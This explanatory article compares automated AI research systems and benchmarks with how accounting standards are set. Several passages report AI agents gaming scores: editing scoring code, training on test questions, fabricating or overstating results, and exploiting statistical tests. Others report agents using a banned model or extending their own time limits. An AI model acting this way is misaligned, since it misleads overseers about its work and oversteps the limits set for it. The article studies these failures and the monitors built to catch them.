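# Automated AI Research, Machine-Made Accounting Standards and the Future of Human Research Institutions

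## The steps of AI research and of accounting standard-setting

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to develop AI, from choosing a question to reporting the result. These systems are AI agents, language models that work toward a goal over many steps using tools such as a code editor, a web browser or rented computers. An accounting standard is an authoritative rule on what companies must report about their finances and how they must measure it. In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) sets these rules. Many other countries use the IFRS Accounting Standards, issued by the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB).

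If agents can do AI research, they might also be able to invent accounting standards. It is unclear how much work that would leave for the boards that write standards now, or for the journals and committees that judge research. An answer has to start with the steps people in the two fields carry out, because some look far easier to automate than others.

### A research project, step by step

Language models do not take in a sentence as it stands. A program known as a tokenizer first cuts the text into short pieces, and a tokenizer built for everyday prose may chop the name of a chemical compound into fragments that mean nothing on their own. Oh and colleagues, in a 2025 conference paper, tried to repair this by building knowledge of materials science into the tokenizer. A project of that kind is small enough to show every step of AI research:

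1. Choosing a question. Does a tokenizer that knows about materials help a model to extract facts from papers in materials science?
2. Designing a test. The researcher picks the texts, the existing tokenizers to beat (the baselines) and a measure of success.
3. Writing the code for the new tokenizer and fitting it to the program that trains the model.
4. Running the experiments, once with each tokenizer.
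5. Interpreting the results. A gain may come from luck, or from some other change that slipped in, and the researcher often revises the idea and runs everything again.
6. Writing up the method, the scores and their limits.
7. Review, in which other researchers judge whether the evidence supports the claim and whether the claim deserves publication.

The measure here is the F1 score, which combines two fractions. Precision (P) is the share of the model's answers that are right, recall (R) is the share of the right answers that the model finds, and F1 = 2PR/(P + R). If a text names 16 materials and the model flags 10 names, 8 of them correctly, precision is 0.8, recall is 0.5, and F1 is about 0.62.

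*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) turned this project and four others into tests for AI agents. For this project, it removed the published method from the code but kept the data, baselines and scoring program. An agent then had 12 hours and $10 of paid model use to find its own method for raising the F1 scores on 12 sub-tasks. People had already chosen the question and the measure, but the agent had to supply the idea, write the code, run the experiments and learn from them.

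That makes it a verifiable task, one whose result a program can score against a fixed measure. In open-ended research, the investigator must also decide what to test and what would count as an answer. Whether F1 is a good measure for a chemist looking for a better battery material is an open-ended question that no scoring program can settle. Garikaparthi and colleagues began with 1,387 conference papers and ended with five tasks. They filtered out surveys, analyses and theory, so the test excluded the kinds of work that are harder to score. They also filtered out papers whose experiments needed too much computing power, so the ratio of tasks to papers does not measure how much of AI research a program could score.

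An agent can raise a fixed score without doing the research. It can edit the scoring program, train on the test data or write the desired numbers into the results, so the team ran a second agent over the logs to look for such tricks. They had considered having a language model grade the work, but rejected this because superficial novelty can fool such a judge. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 beat the baselines in only one of 15 runs, though in that run it also beat the published human solution. These results come from 2025 models and are a poor guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026.

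### One lease under two rules

A company rents a machine for three years and pays $10,000 at the end of each year. One possible rule treats the contract as plain rent: the company reports an expense of $10,000 a year and no debt. Another rule treats it as a purchase on credit. The company has obtained the right to use a machine and owes three payments for it, so on the first day it records an asset and a debt, both equal to the present value of the payments (the sum that, invested today, would just cover them). At an interest rate of 10% the present value is

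10,000/1.1 + 10,000/1.1² + 10,000/1.1³ ≈ $24,869.

Each year the company then reports a cost of $8,290, a third of the asset, because a third of the right to use the machine has run out. It also reports 10% interest on the remaining debt.

| Rule | Expense, year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total | Debt on the first day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 | none |
| Purchase on credit | $10,776 | $10,025 | $9,199 | $30,000 | $24,869 |

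The machine and the cash are the same in both rows, but under the second rule the company looks less profitable in its first year and much more indebted, which may matter to a bank deciding whether to lend. Each rule contains an accounting measure, a formula or method that turns facts about a company into a number. A program can easily check whether the company applied either measure correctly, but which measure a standard should require depends on what readers of accounts need to know and how much the figures cost to produce.

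Neither board expects to settle such choices by calculation. The FASB's *Rules of Procedure* (2011) acknowledge that reliable cost-benefit figures are seldom possible. Under the current *Due Process Handbook* (2026) of the IFRS Foundation, which oversees the IASB, a board need not quantify the overall effect of a new standard. The two boards argued about leases for years. In April 2013 the FASB decided to publish a revised proposal. According to Mondaq's *On the Horizon* (2013), the proposal would have used two patterns of expense and treated only some leases as financing. The Accountant reported that the pattern would have depended on whether the company used up a significant part of the asset during the lease, and that some of the members who voted against the plan thought it too complex.

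### From agenda request to final standard

The FASB has seven full-time members, as CPA Practice Advisor's *Hillary Salo Tapped as Next FASB Chair* confirmed in August 2026. The trustees of the Financial Accounting Foundation, a private body, appoint them for up to two five-year terms and look for experience in investing, accounting, business and research. Umesh (2026), in *FAF appoints Disney executive Brent Woodford to FASB*, reported in November that the trustees' latest choice comes from a large company that has to apply the rules. The IASB's constitution provides for 14 members: four each from Asia-Oceania, Europe and the Americas, one from Africa and one from any region. In August the IFRS Foundation (2026) proposed reducing the board to between eight and 12 members, with ten expected from 2028, and took comments until 16 November. In the same month, Cohn (2026), in *New chairs named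 for IASB, IFRS Foundation*, reported the choice of Sam Woods as the IASB's next chair.

A project at the FASB generally starts with a request from outside. Brandon Browne, a fellow on the FASB's staff, said in PwC's podcast *Setting the standard* (2026) that the staff then research the problem and bring it to the board, which adds it to the agenda only if a majority agrees. Members ask whether the problem is widespread, has clear limits and seems feasible to solve. The chair alone decided the agenda until 2013, when the trustees gave the decision to the whole board, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *New agenda process seeks transparency for FASB, GASB* (2013). The board's latest general consultation, which opened in January 2025, drew more than 100 responses. Partly as a result, the board took up a project on which stablecoins, crypto tokens designed to hold a steady value, count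 as cash equivalents. It declined a project on payments that airlines receive from their vendors.

The IASB puts more weight on research before it commits to a project. Its staff, or outsiders such as academics and national standard-setters, collect evidence that current reporting is deficient and compare possible remedies. For a major change, the board normally also publishes a discussion paper. It can then add a project by a simple majority vote of the members present at a public meeting, if it expects the benefits to exceed the costs.

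After further public meetings, the board publishes an exposure draft, which is a proposed standard, for comment together with its reasons. The IFRS Foundation normally requires a comment period of at least 120 days. The trustees' oversight committee can approve a shorter period, down to 30 days, for a narrow and urgent matter. Anything shorter needs the consent of 75% of the trustees, and even they cannot eliminate the comment period. The FASB has looser guidelines of 60 days or longer for a comprehensive change and 25 or longer for a narrower one. Its actual periods have included 120 days for the 2013 lease proposal, 90 for FASB's *Codification Improvements* (2025), a package of small corrections, and 60 for the changes to hedge accounting that CFO Dive covered.

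Anyone may answer with a comment letter, including companies, auditors and investors. IASB members are to weigh the analysis and evidence in the letters rather than count them as votes. Because investors write fewer letters than their stake would suggest, the board must also seek out their views by other means. The recent revision of the handbook itself drew only 39 letters, according to the IFRS Foundation's *Amendments to the Due Process Handbook* (2026). If the comments lead to fundamental changes on which the public has had no say, the board may have to publish a second draft and wait for comments again. The FASB added a project on disclosures in interim reports to its agenda in May 2014 and issued a proposal about seven years later. It then decided to seek comments on a revised version, according to Thomson Reuters' *FASB to re-expose proposal on interim disclosure rules for public comment*.

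Both boards vote by ballot, once to publish the draft and again to issue the final standard. The FASB requires a majority of the full board, or four of seven members. The SEC Historical Society's *Richard C. Adkerson Gallery on the SEC Role in Accounting Standards Setting* traces this threshold from 5–2 at the start to 4–3 in 1977, back to 5–2 in 1991 to try to slow controversial standards, and to 4–3 again in 2002. The IASB requires nine votes from a board of 14, or eight from a smaller one, and an abstention counts as a vote against. With only ten members, three dissenters could therefore block any standard, so the IFRS Foundation proposed a new threshold of a simple majority plus one, or seven votes out of ten. Both boards publish dissenters' reasons with the standard. An IASB member cannot dissent from only part of a standard.

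The last step is a review, which comes years later. The IASB must review every new standard and major amendment, normally starting within five years of the date it takes effect, and ask whether the benefits are well below what the board expected or the costs well above. IFRS 16, its standard on leases, is at this stage, and in May the IFRS Foundation (2026) listed the review's next milestone for the second half of the year. Of all the steps, this one is the closest to reading the result of an experiment, but the experiment is weak because every company applying the standard changed its accounts and few comparable ones kept the old rule. Anyone may ask the FASB in writing to re-examine a standard, but must give reasons and propose a solution.

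### Three meanings of inventing a standard

People who ask whether AI could invent an accounting standard may have different achievements in mind. The first is finding a new measure. Valuing a lease at the present value of its payments and showing the result as a debt was once a new idea, and nobody needs a board's permission to publish such an idea. The work resembles the tokenizer project, and it can become a verifiable task if someone fixes a score in advance, such as how well the reported debt predicts which companies later fail to repay their loans. Choosing that score is still open-ended, because a measure that predicts default well may be of little use to a shareholder.

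Drafting the text of a rule is a separate job. The formula for the lease takes one line, but the standard must also state which contracts count as leases, which interest rate applies, what happens if the company extends the contract, and how companies switch from the old rule. A FASB draft must also explain why the board rejected the alternatives. The boards' technical staff already do much of this writing, while the members decide the content and check that the text matches their decisions. A machine could take over much of the drafting while the members keep the power to decide.

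The third meaning is making the rule binding, which takes more than a good measure or clear prose. A draft does not bind companies until a board has voted for it and regulators or legislators back the result. The IASB may borrow text from another standard-setter, but the IFRS Foundation requires it to run its own consultation and vote, even if the other body has already consulted the public. Text from an AI agent would presumably have to go through at least the same steps. The present rules also forbid proxy voting, even by a colleague, so an IASB member could hardly delegate a vote to a program.

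## The AI Scientist, a system that writes whole research papers

The ResearchGym tests gave each agent a question and a way of scoring the answer, but the AI Scientist needs neither. A person names an area of machine learning, and the program chooses a question, runs experiments, writes a paper and reviews it, which covers all seven steps of a research project. Sakana AI, the Tokyo company behind the system, says publication took a year and a half of work. *Nature* published the main account, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* by Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in March. A longer version, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* by Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), lists the authors in a different order and adds the prompts, counts of discarded attempts and reviewers' comments.

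### From an idea to a manuscript

The AI Scientist is a scaffold, software that gives existing language models tools, memory and instructions. The earlier of its two versions starts from a template, a short working program written by people. One template, for example, trains a small language model on the works of Shakespeare. The scaffold prompts a model to act as an ambitious PhD student and propose experiments that the template makes possible. For each idea, the model writes a title and a plan, then scores the idea out of ten for interest, novelty and feasibility. The scaffold stores the ideas in an archive, and the model varies them to develop new ones.

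The model then checks whether the idea is new. It searches Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, for up to ten rounds, and drops the idea if it finds a paper that overlaps too much. Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that the system may still write a paper without noticing that somebody has already explored the idea. They also report that, in one case, a human team later published work very similar to one of the system's proposals, and carried it out better.

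For an idea that survives, the model plans up to five experiments, and a coding assistant named Aider edits the template to run them. If the program crashes, Aider gets the error message and up to four attempts to fix the code. The model takes notes after every run. It then produces the figures with a plotting script, fills in a blank conference paper section by section from the notes, and spends up to 20 rounds looking for work to cite. Each paper cost roughly $10 to $15. Many ideas never became finished papers. With a template on diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise in steps, Claude Sonnet 3.5 turned 51 ideas into 37 finished papers. GPT-4o finished 16, mainly because it struggled with the typesetting language.

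A template confines the system to questions that one program can answer. The later version writes its own code from scratch and searches a tree of experiments instead of working through a list. Each node is one attempt, with a plan, a script, the results and the figures. If the script crashes, the scaffold marks the node as buggy. A model that can read images also inspects the charts, and a node can be marked as buggy just for a missing legend. The scaffold then picks several nodes to extend at once. With a preset probability, it picks a buggy node and adds a child node that tries to fix the code. Otherwise, it picks the working node that a model rates most promising and adds a child that tries to improve on it.

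The search has four stages. The first ends when a basic prototype runs, and the second tunes settings such as the learning rate. The third carries out the research plan until the computing budget runs out. The fourth is an ablation study, which removes parts of the method to find out which of them matter. After each stage, a model chooses the best node, and the next stage starts from it. The scaffold also repeats experiments with different random numbers and reports the average and spread of the results, which helps because picking the best of many attempts tends to favour lucky ones. A paper takes from several hours to more than 15 hours to produce.

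The team ran the system with few restrictions on what its code could do. When an experiment hit its time limit, the model sometimes edited the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. In another run, the code kept relaunching itself until the number of processes got out of control.

### The automated reviewer

In the last phase, OpenAI's o4-mini, a small reasoning model, reviews the manuscript. It follows the reviewer guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and returns scores, strengths, weaknesses and a decision. The system collects five such reviews, and o4-mini then acts as the conference official who weighs them and decides whether to accept the paper.

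To validate this reviewer, Lu and colleagues ran it on papers that ICLR, another leading conference, had already accepted or rejected. One set held 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, some of which the model may have met in training. The other set dated from 2025, after its training data ended. For a human benchmark they took an experiment of 2021 in which NeurIPS sent the same submissions to two separate committees. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of two shares: the accepted papers that the reviewer also accepts, and the rejected papers that it also rejects. One NeurIPS committee accepted 99 of the 206 papers that the other had accepted, and rejected 462 of the 558 that the other had rejected:

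(99/206 + 462/558) / 2 ≈ (0.48 + 0.83) / 2 ≈ 0.65

The team gives this figure as 0.66. The automated reviewer scored 0.69 on the older papers and 0.66 on those from 2025, so on this measure it did as well as people. But it made the opposite mistakes. The human committee rejected 52% of the papers that its counterpart had accepted and accepted 17% of those that its counterpart had rejected. On the 2025 papers, the automated reviewer rejected 17% of the good ones and accepted 52% of the bad ones. That makes it a poor filter for a system that can produce dozens of manuscripts. The balance between the two kinds of error also depends heavily on the prompt. In a separate trial, an instruction to reject when in doubt cut wrongful acceptances from 45% to 18% but raised wrongful rejections from 15% to 41%.

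The team says the comparison is loose in other ways. The two conferences had different submissions. The accepted ICLR papers were final versions, which their authors could improve after review, while the rejected ones were the original submissions.

Lu and colleagues used the reviewer to compare papers that The AI Scientist had written with different models, from GPT-4 to Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5. Scores rose with the model's release date, which accounted for about half of the variation (R² = 0.517). They also rose when the tree search used more nodes. With the newest models, the average paper came close to the borderline for a workshop, a smaller meeting attached to a conference. Each point on that trend is based on only three or six papers, though. No person scored them, so some of the rise could come from newer models writing in a way that o4-mini rates more highly.

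### Three manuscripts at a workshop

In 2025, the team submitted three manuscripts written by the later version to an ICLR workshop on the failures and limits of deep learning, with the consent of the conference, the workshop's organisers and a university ethics board. The human reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones.

People chose the three. They first looked for ideas that fitted the workshop and seemed within reach of the models. They then discarded experiments whose code failed or did not test the stated hypothesis, and finally manuscripts with broken citations, missing figures or the wrong length. They did not edit the text. Yamada and colleagues give the numbers at each step:

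| Manuscript submitted | Ideas to choose from | Experimental attempts | Write-ups | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularization | 25 | 8 | 24 | Scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the threshold |
| Label noise | the same 25 | 6 | 7 | Below the threshold |
| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 | Below the threshold |

The successful manuscript's average score was 6.33, which was above the workshop's average acceptance threshold and in the top 45% of submissions. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it. The team withdrew it, as it had decided beforehand to do with all three manuscripts whatever their scores. It did not want to set a precedent before the field had rules for disclosing and judging such papers. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. The team's own researchers reviewed the three manuscripts and found none good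 enough for the main conference.

Lu and colleagues argue that the selection only saved money, since the system would have produced the same three papers without it, along with many others. That is correct, but someone would still have had to find those three among 37 write-ups. The automated reviewer was not ready to do this. With its usual prompt, it rated all three below the standard for a conference, and it identified the successful one only after the team had recalibrated it for a workshop.

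### One paper and its errors

A neural network that can handle addition and multiplication separately may still fail on an expression that combines them in a new way. Success at such combinations is called compositional generalization, and the successful manuscript tried to improve it in an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time. The network first turns each item into a list of numbers, its embedding. Training normally minimizes the error on the task, E. The AI Scientist's idea was to minimize

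E + λD

where D grows as the embeddings of successive items move further apart, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The system tried it on artificial arithmetic problems. The penalty did not help the network with the test problems and sometimes made it worse, especially on complex ones. The system wrote this up as a negative result, which suited a workshop about ideas that had failed.

Yamada and colleagues later reviewed the code and found that about 57% of the test set also appeared in the training set, because the program had generated problems for both at random without checking for duplicates. This is a serious flaw in a study of how networks handle unseen problems. A network can answer a repeated problem from memory, so the test provides little evidence about whether the penalty helps with new ones. The manuscript also credits the LSTM to a 2016 textbook, although Hochreiter and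 Schmidhuber introduced it in 1997, and doesn't convincingly explain why keeping neighbouring embeddings similar should help a network combine operations.

Two of the reviewers noticed some of this. The one who gave a 7 liked the idea and the comparison with a baseline, but wanted a more intuitive explanation of the penalty and a test on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The other gave a 6, with low confidence, and asked for a wider range of tasks. Neither mentioned the duplicates, which are hard to spot without the code. The first reviewer, who claimed to be fairly confident, also wrote that the penalty acted on the network's hidden state, its running memory. In the code it acted on the embeddings, but the manuscript is unclear about this.

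### Counting the failed attempts

One of the three manuscripts was accepted, but about two would have been if each had had the workshop's average chance of 70%. A single acceptance is weaker evidence of a system's ability when the system has submitted more papers. Suppose that each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, independently of the others. The chance of at least one acceptance in n submissions is then 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 27% for three submissions and 96% for 30. If a developer announces one acceptance without disclosing 29 rejections, readers can't distinguish that record from a first paper being accepted.

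The AI Scientist's team disclosed its three submissions and said it had tried no other venue. The result is therefore good evidence that the system can sometimes write a paper that passes a fairly lenient review. It is much weaker evidence of how often the system can do so, because people picked the entries.

Intology, another developer, went further with a system named Zochi. *zochi publishes a paper*, on the forum LessWrong, includes Intology's announcement that ACL, a leading conference on language processing, had accepted a Zochi paper for its main proceedings, a much higher bar than a workshop. Intology said Zochi had passed review independently, but Yamada and colleagues, who built a competing system, describe a collaboration in which people steered the experiments and made the figures. The acceptance would be stronger evidence of Zochi's ability if Intology had submitted one manuscript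 rather than dozens, and stronger still if nobody had helped.

### FARS and its 166 papers

One way around the problem is to publish everything. Analemma, an AI company, did this with its Fully Automated Research System (FARS), which began a public run on 12 February 2026, according to *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026). *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a reported cost of $104,000 for just over 100 papers. The run continued after that, and Analemma's final account, *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), puts the total at 166 papers in 417 hours for about $186,000, or $1,120 a paper.

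People gave the system nine starting topics, such as memory in AI agents, but it was free to choose others, and 94 of the papers, more than half, fell outside the nine. One group of agents reads the literature, proposes a hypothesis and criticizes it. A planning agent then breaks the study into an ordered list of small jobs, because unaided models tend to rush through long tasks and mark them finished too early. The scaffold assigns these jobs one at a time. Before any writing starts, another agent links each central claim to the files that support it. Each paper is short and covers a single hypothesis, and the system can still write a paper when the hypothesis fails.

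Fifty-five volunteers recruited by Analemma then wrote 282 reviews of 140 papers, with access to the code, logs and raw data. They used ICLR's scale of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, on which a 6 means acceptance, and were told not to mark a paper down for being short. The average paper scored 3.23, and nobody gave any paper more than a 6.

Sixteen papers (11.4%) averaged 6, but 14 of those had only one reviewer. Among the 95 papers with two or three reviewers, two averaged 6. The 11.4% figure overstates the system's performance, since one generous reviewer was enough. The result for the 95 papers may understate it, because no scores were above 6, so a paper could average 6 only if every reviewer gave it a 6. The panel also saw no papers by people, so we can't tell from its scores how a typical human submission would have done under the same rules.

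The reviewers formally reported integrity problems in 39 of the 140 papers. Some results did not match the logs, some citations did not lead to a source, and some methods described in the text were missing from the code. The reviewers complained more often of thin evidence, such as too few datasets or weak baselines. The papers scored higher for presentation than for soundness or contribution, so a reader who judged them by their polish would have overrated them.

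One FARS paper that was popular online shows how hard the flaws can be to see. Many large models consist partly of sub-networks called experts, and send each piece of text to only a few of them. The paper's version of the usual method reserved room for 43 pieces per expert and mostly sent padding. FARS proposed sending 16 first and any overflow in a second pass, and reported a large gain in speed. Mao (2026), in *How Is FARS, The Fully Automated Research System?*, could not see where the gain came from, since the second pass would need room for the other 27. Mao had Claude Sonnet 4.6 examine the published code, and it found that the second pass had room for only 16, so some text could be lost. The whole gain came from three defects that slowed the code for the older method.

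### What 117 agent-written papers looked like from the inside

Analemma also compared FARS with earlier systems, using a public Stanford tool that reviews manuscripts automatically. FARS averaged 5.00 out of 10, The AI Scientist's earlier version 2.29 and its later version 2.40, though the last figure rests on only three papers. Zhang and colleagues tested the tool's reliability on 200 human-written ICLR papers. It gave accepted papers an average of 5.59 and rejected ones 5.34, a gap of 0.25. The gap was 1.52 in the conference's own reviews. This comparison is unfair to the tool, because the human scores helped decide which papers were accepted, but a gap of 0.25 is still too small to tell good papers from bad ones reliably.

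The same team, at Cornell University, also had three commercial coding agents carry out whole research projects, given a topic in computer science and short guidelines on how to do research. Each agent made three attempts at each of 13 topics, producing 117 papers in total for about $9 each. The Stanford tool scored each paper. All three agents then reviewed every paper with access to its code and logs, and two of the researchers checked each one by hand.

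| Agent and model | Score from the manuscript alone | Score with code and logs | Papers that did not match their own files | Papers with false references | Papers with too few experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% | 26% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% | 41% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% | 82% |

Judged by the manuscripts alone, Claude Code appears to do better than FARS and to fall between rejected and accepted human papers, but its files undermine that ranking. In a study of compilers, the programs that translate code for a machine, Claude Code reported results on 87 test programs when its files supported only 20. Kimi Code went further in a paper on image recognition by writing the target results into the program and generating the "measurements" by adding random variation around them. Codex made up few results,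 partly because it attempted little work. It often ran a small pilot study and labelled it as one.

The fall in scores between the first two columns is harder to interpret than the percentages, because both the reviewers and the evidence changed. Kimi Code gave the 117 papers an average of 5.69 and Codex gave the same papers 2.89, so part of the fall may reflect the change of reviewer. The percentages come from people comparing each paper with its files, which depends less on subjective judgment.

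A shortage of computing power does not seem to explain the weak experiments. When the team reran eight topics with Codex on much faster hardware, the average score fell from 4.50 to 4.26. Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the 117 papers would get into a leading conference. The highest average from the agent reviewers was 6, on a scale where their guidelines set acceptance at 8. Newer models have since replaced all three that the team tested. The team's strictest check compared papers with their own code and logs, but the team ran the 200 human-written ICLR papers only through the Stanford tool, so it is unknown how many of them would have passed.

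## Agents that improve AI models against an automatic score

Reviewers needed code, logs and many hours of reading to tell which of the agents' papers were sound. An agent that only has to lower a model's error rate is much easier to check, because a program can measure the error before and after each change. Agents have made real progress on such tasks. They have also found ways to improve the score without improving the model, and some of their legitimate gains disappeared when researchers tried the methods in other settings.

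### The loop in Autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, drew wide attention with Autoresearch, an open-source project in which an agent improves the training of a small language model. A guide to its code, *Autoresearch*, sets out the loop:

1. The agent reads its instructions and forms a hypothesis, for instance that a deeper network would learn better.
2. It edits the training script and saves the new version alongside the old ones.
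3. It runs the script for five minutes.
4. It reads the validation score, which measures the model's error on text kept out of training.
5. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the change. If not, it restores the previous version.
6. It records the result and starts again.

Every run lasts five minutes, so a bigger network gets no more time than a simple change of settings. The score is in bits per byte, and lower is better. If the model gave probability p to the piece of text that came next, that piece adds −log₂ p bits to the total, so a piece with a probability of 1/2 adds one bit and a piece with a probability of 1/8 adds three. A model that totals 1,234 bits over 1,000 bytes of text scores 1.234. Garry's List notes that this measure does not depend on the size of the model's vocabulary, so it allows a fair comparison between different network designs.

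A few rounds might go like this, with invented numbers:

| Round | Change | Score | Decision | Best so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 1.000 | | 1.000 |
| 1 | Add two layers | 0.991 | Keep | 0.991 |
| 2 | Double the learning rate | 1.014 | Discard | 0.991 |
| 3 | Process fewer examples at a time | 0.986 | Keep | 0.986 |
| 4 | Start from smaller random weights | 0.985 | Keep | 0.985 |

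The gain in round 4 is so small that it could be luck. If chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of 0.002, an agent that tried 100 useless changes would keep about four of them on average, and its best score would look about 0.005 better than it should. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that Karpathy's agents ran 700 experiments in two days. At that speed, an agent that never repeats its promising runs can collect many lucky ones.

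### Picking the best of many runs

A fixed score also lets developers use agents that usually fail. In ResearchGym, the GPT-5 agent beat the baselines in only one of 15 runs, and Garikaparthi and colleagues saw a similar gap between best and typical runs with Claude Code (Opus 4.5) and Codex (GPT-5.2). Somebody would have to read all 15 manuscripts to find one good one, but a scoring program can identify a successful run immediately. At the GPT-5 agent's success rate, 45 independent runs would have about a 96% chance of at least one success and would cost at most $10 each in model use.

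*ML-AutoResearch* (Cai, Saeidi and Behl, 2026) measured the same gap on 555 machine learning tasks, with up to 256 attempts by GPT-5 at each. GPT-5 beat the baseline consistently on 31.5% of the tasks and only in some attempts on another 33.3%. Counting the best attempt at each task therefore gives about twice as many improved tasks as counting only consistent improvements. GPT-5 also wrote the tasks and their baselines, so these percentages may not hold for problems that people choose.

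Developers can also use the score to train the agents. In *MLExpert*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) converted past contests from Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions, into practice tasks. Their model first learned from examples of successful work. It then practised by itself, with a reward that ranged from −1 for code that crashed to about 2 for a gold-medal result. On 22 contests kept out of training, its medal rate rose from 37.9% to 72.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger model, reached 77.3% with the same scaffold.

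AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, applies the same principle to algorithms. Language models propose changes to a program, and scores from an automatic evaluator determine which versions are developed further. In July, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, listed it among many recent reports of AI contributions to difficult optimization problems. METR warned that such contributions are hard to weigh against human effort and that the reports are a biased sample.

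### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun makes that comparison easier because people have competed in it for years and published each improvement. Competitors try to train a small language model (124 million parameters) to a set level of error as efficiently as possible. Training is now 31 times faster than at the start. In an April study, METR (2026) traced a 6.7-fold speedup to ideas that contributors imported from elsewhere, a 3.0-fold speedup to ideas they adapted, and a 1.6-fold speedup to ideas they invented, and these factors multiply. People also made most of their progress with existing ideas, although a third of the later records involved something new.

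One track of the contest counts training steps instead of time. Entrants may change only the optimizer (the rule for updating the model's weights after each step) and related settings such as the learning rate. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran agents on this track for two weeks in the spring. The company's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes about 10,000 runs by Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7. The best recipe needed 2,930 steps, against a human baseline of 2,990. But the agents could read the human entries and relied heavily on them, and staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress. In a separate trial, the company told the agents to test only new ideas, and they failed to improve on the baseline.

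In August the company cut off the internet and gave 18 models the same starting recipe, which needed 3,290 steps. By then, a human contributor had claimed a record of 2,600. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs, some lasting more than a week. These results come from its August leaderboard, Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*:

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Agent time | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
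|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 days | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 days | 8% |

In the spring, GPT-5.5 had reached 2,950 steps with far more computing time and access to human entries. Fable 5 did better without that access, though its training data may have included some of the ideas in those entries.

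The company usually started each model at least three times and continued only the most promising run, so the table shows best runs rather than typical ones. Two runs of the same model were about 54 steps apart after 24 hours. The gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5 was only 35 steps then, so the first day's results can't be used to reliably rank those two.

None of the agents found a fundamentally new method, and most came up with similar ideas. The stronger models did better because they ran their experiments more carefully. They repeated borderline tests and returned to discarded ideas once the rest of the recipe had changed, while weaker models dropped an idea after a single bad run or after their own coding error had made it look bad. Fable 5 also tried pairs of changes that were harmful individually but helped together. Autoresearch's simple loop would miss such a pair unless the agent happened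 to make both changes at once.

In earlier trials, some agents exploited the statistical test by adjusting how many runs they counted. Prime Intellect therefore required exactly eight runs for each record, with random seeds that the agents could not change. The average error had to fall below 3.27859 instead of the official 3.28, so the chance of passing by luck alone was about one in a thousand. A monitoring model checked the runs every hour and found no cheating in hundreds of reports.

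### PostTrainBench

After its first round of training, a language model can continue a text but follows instructions poorly. Developers train it further to make it an assistant, a stage called post-training. *POSTTRAINBENCH* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could do this work. Each agent got a small base model, one benchmark to improve on, internet access and ten hours on a single processor. It had to find the training data and write all the code itself. The test covered all 28 combinations of four base models and seven benchmarks.

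Claude Opus 4.6 had the best average in March 2026, and newer models have since replaced it. The table compares its scores, in percent, with those of the untrained models and of the official assistants that the base models' developers had made:

| Benchmark | Base model | Base model shown a few examples | Best agent | Official assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
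| School arithmetic | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Programming | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

The agent tripled the base models' average score, but much of that gain probably came from teaching them to give answers in the right format. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt could achieve most of the gain without any training. This prompting did slightly better than the agent on four of the seven benchmarks, and the agent's lead in the average comes almost entirely from function calling.

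The most striking single result also came from function calling, where an agent using GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought one of Google's small models to 89%, while Google's own assistant version of the model scored 67%. The agent took ten hours and Google presumably took far longer, but Google was building a model for conversation, coding and many languages, while the agent could focus on one benchmark. Rank and colleagues accept that the result does not show that agents could produce a good general assistant.

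Some agents cheated. In early trials, one altered the scoring code, and another submitted a model that had already been post-trained. The team then tightened the instructions and had a language model check every run for violations. An agent found to have broken the rules lost its gains on that run. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a later test of cheating by agents, notes that several of PostTrainBench's rules are specific enough to look like patches for earlier incidents.

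Even with these rules, the checks raised 23 flags for training on test material, across five agents. Some agents copied the test questions. Others rewrote them slightly, or studied which questions the model had failed and made training examples to match. One agent acknowledged that it was banned from using a paid model to generate training data, then used one anyway after hours of failed attempts. The researchers suspect that the ban was no longer in the text the agent could see.

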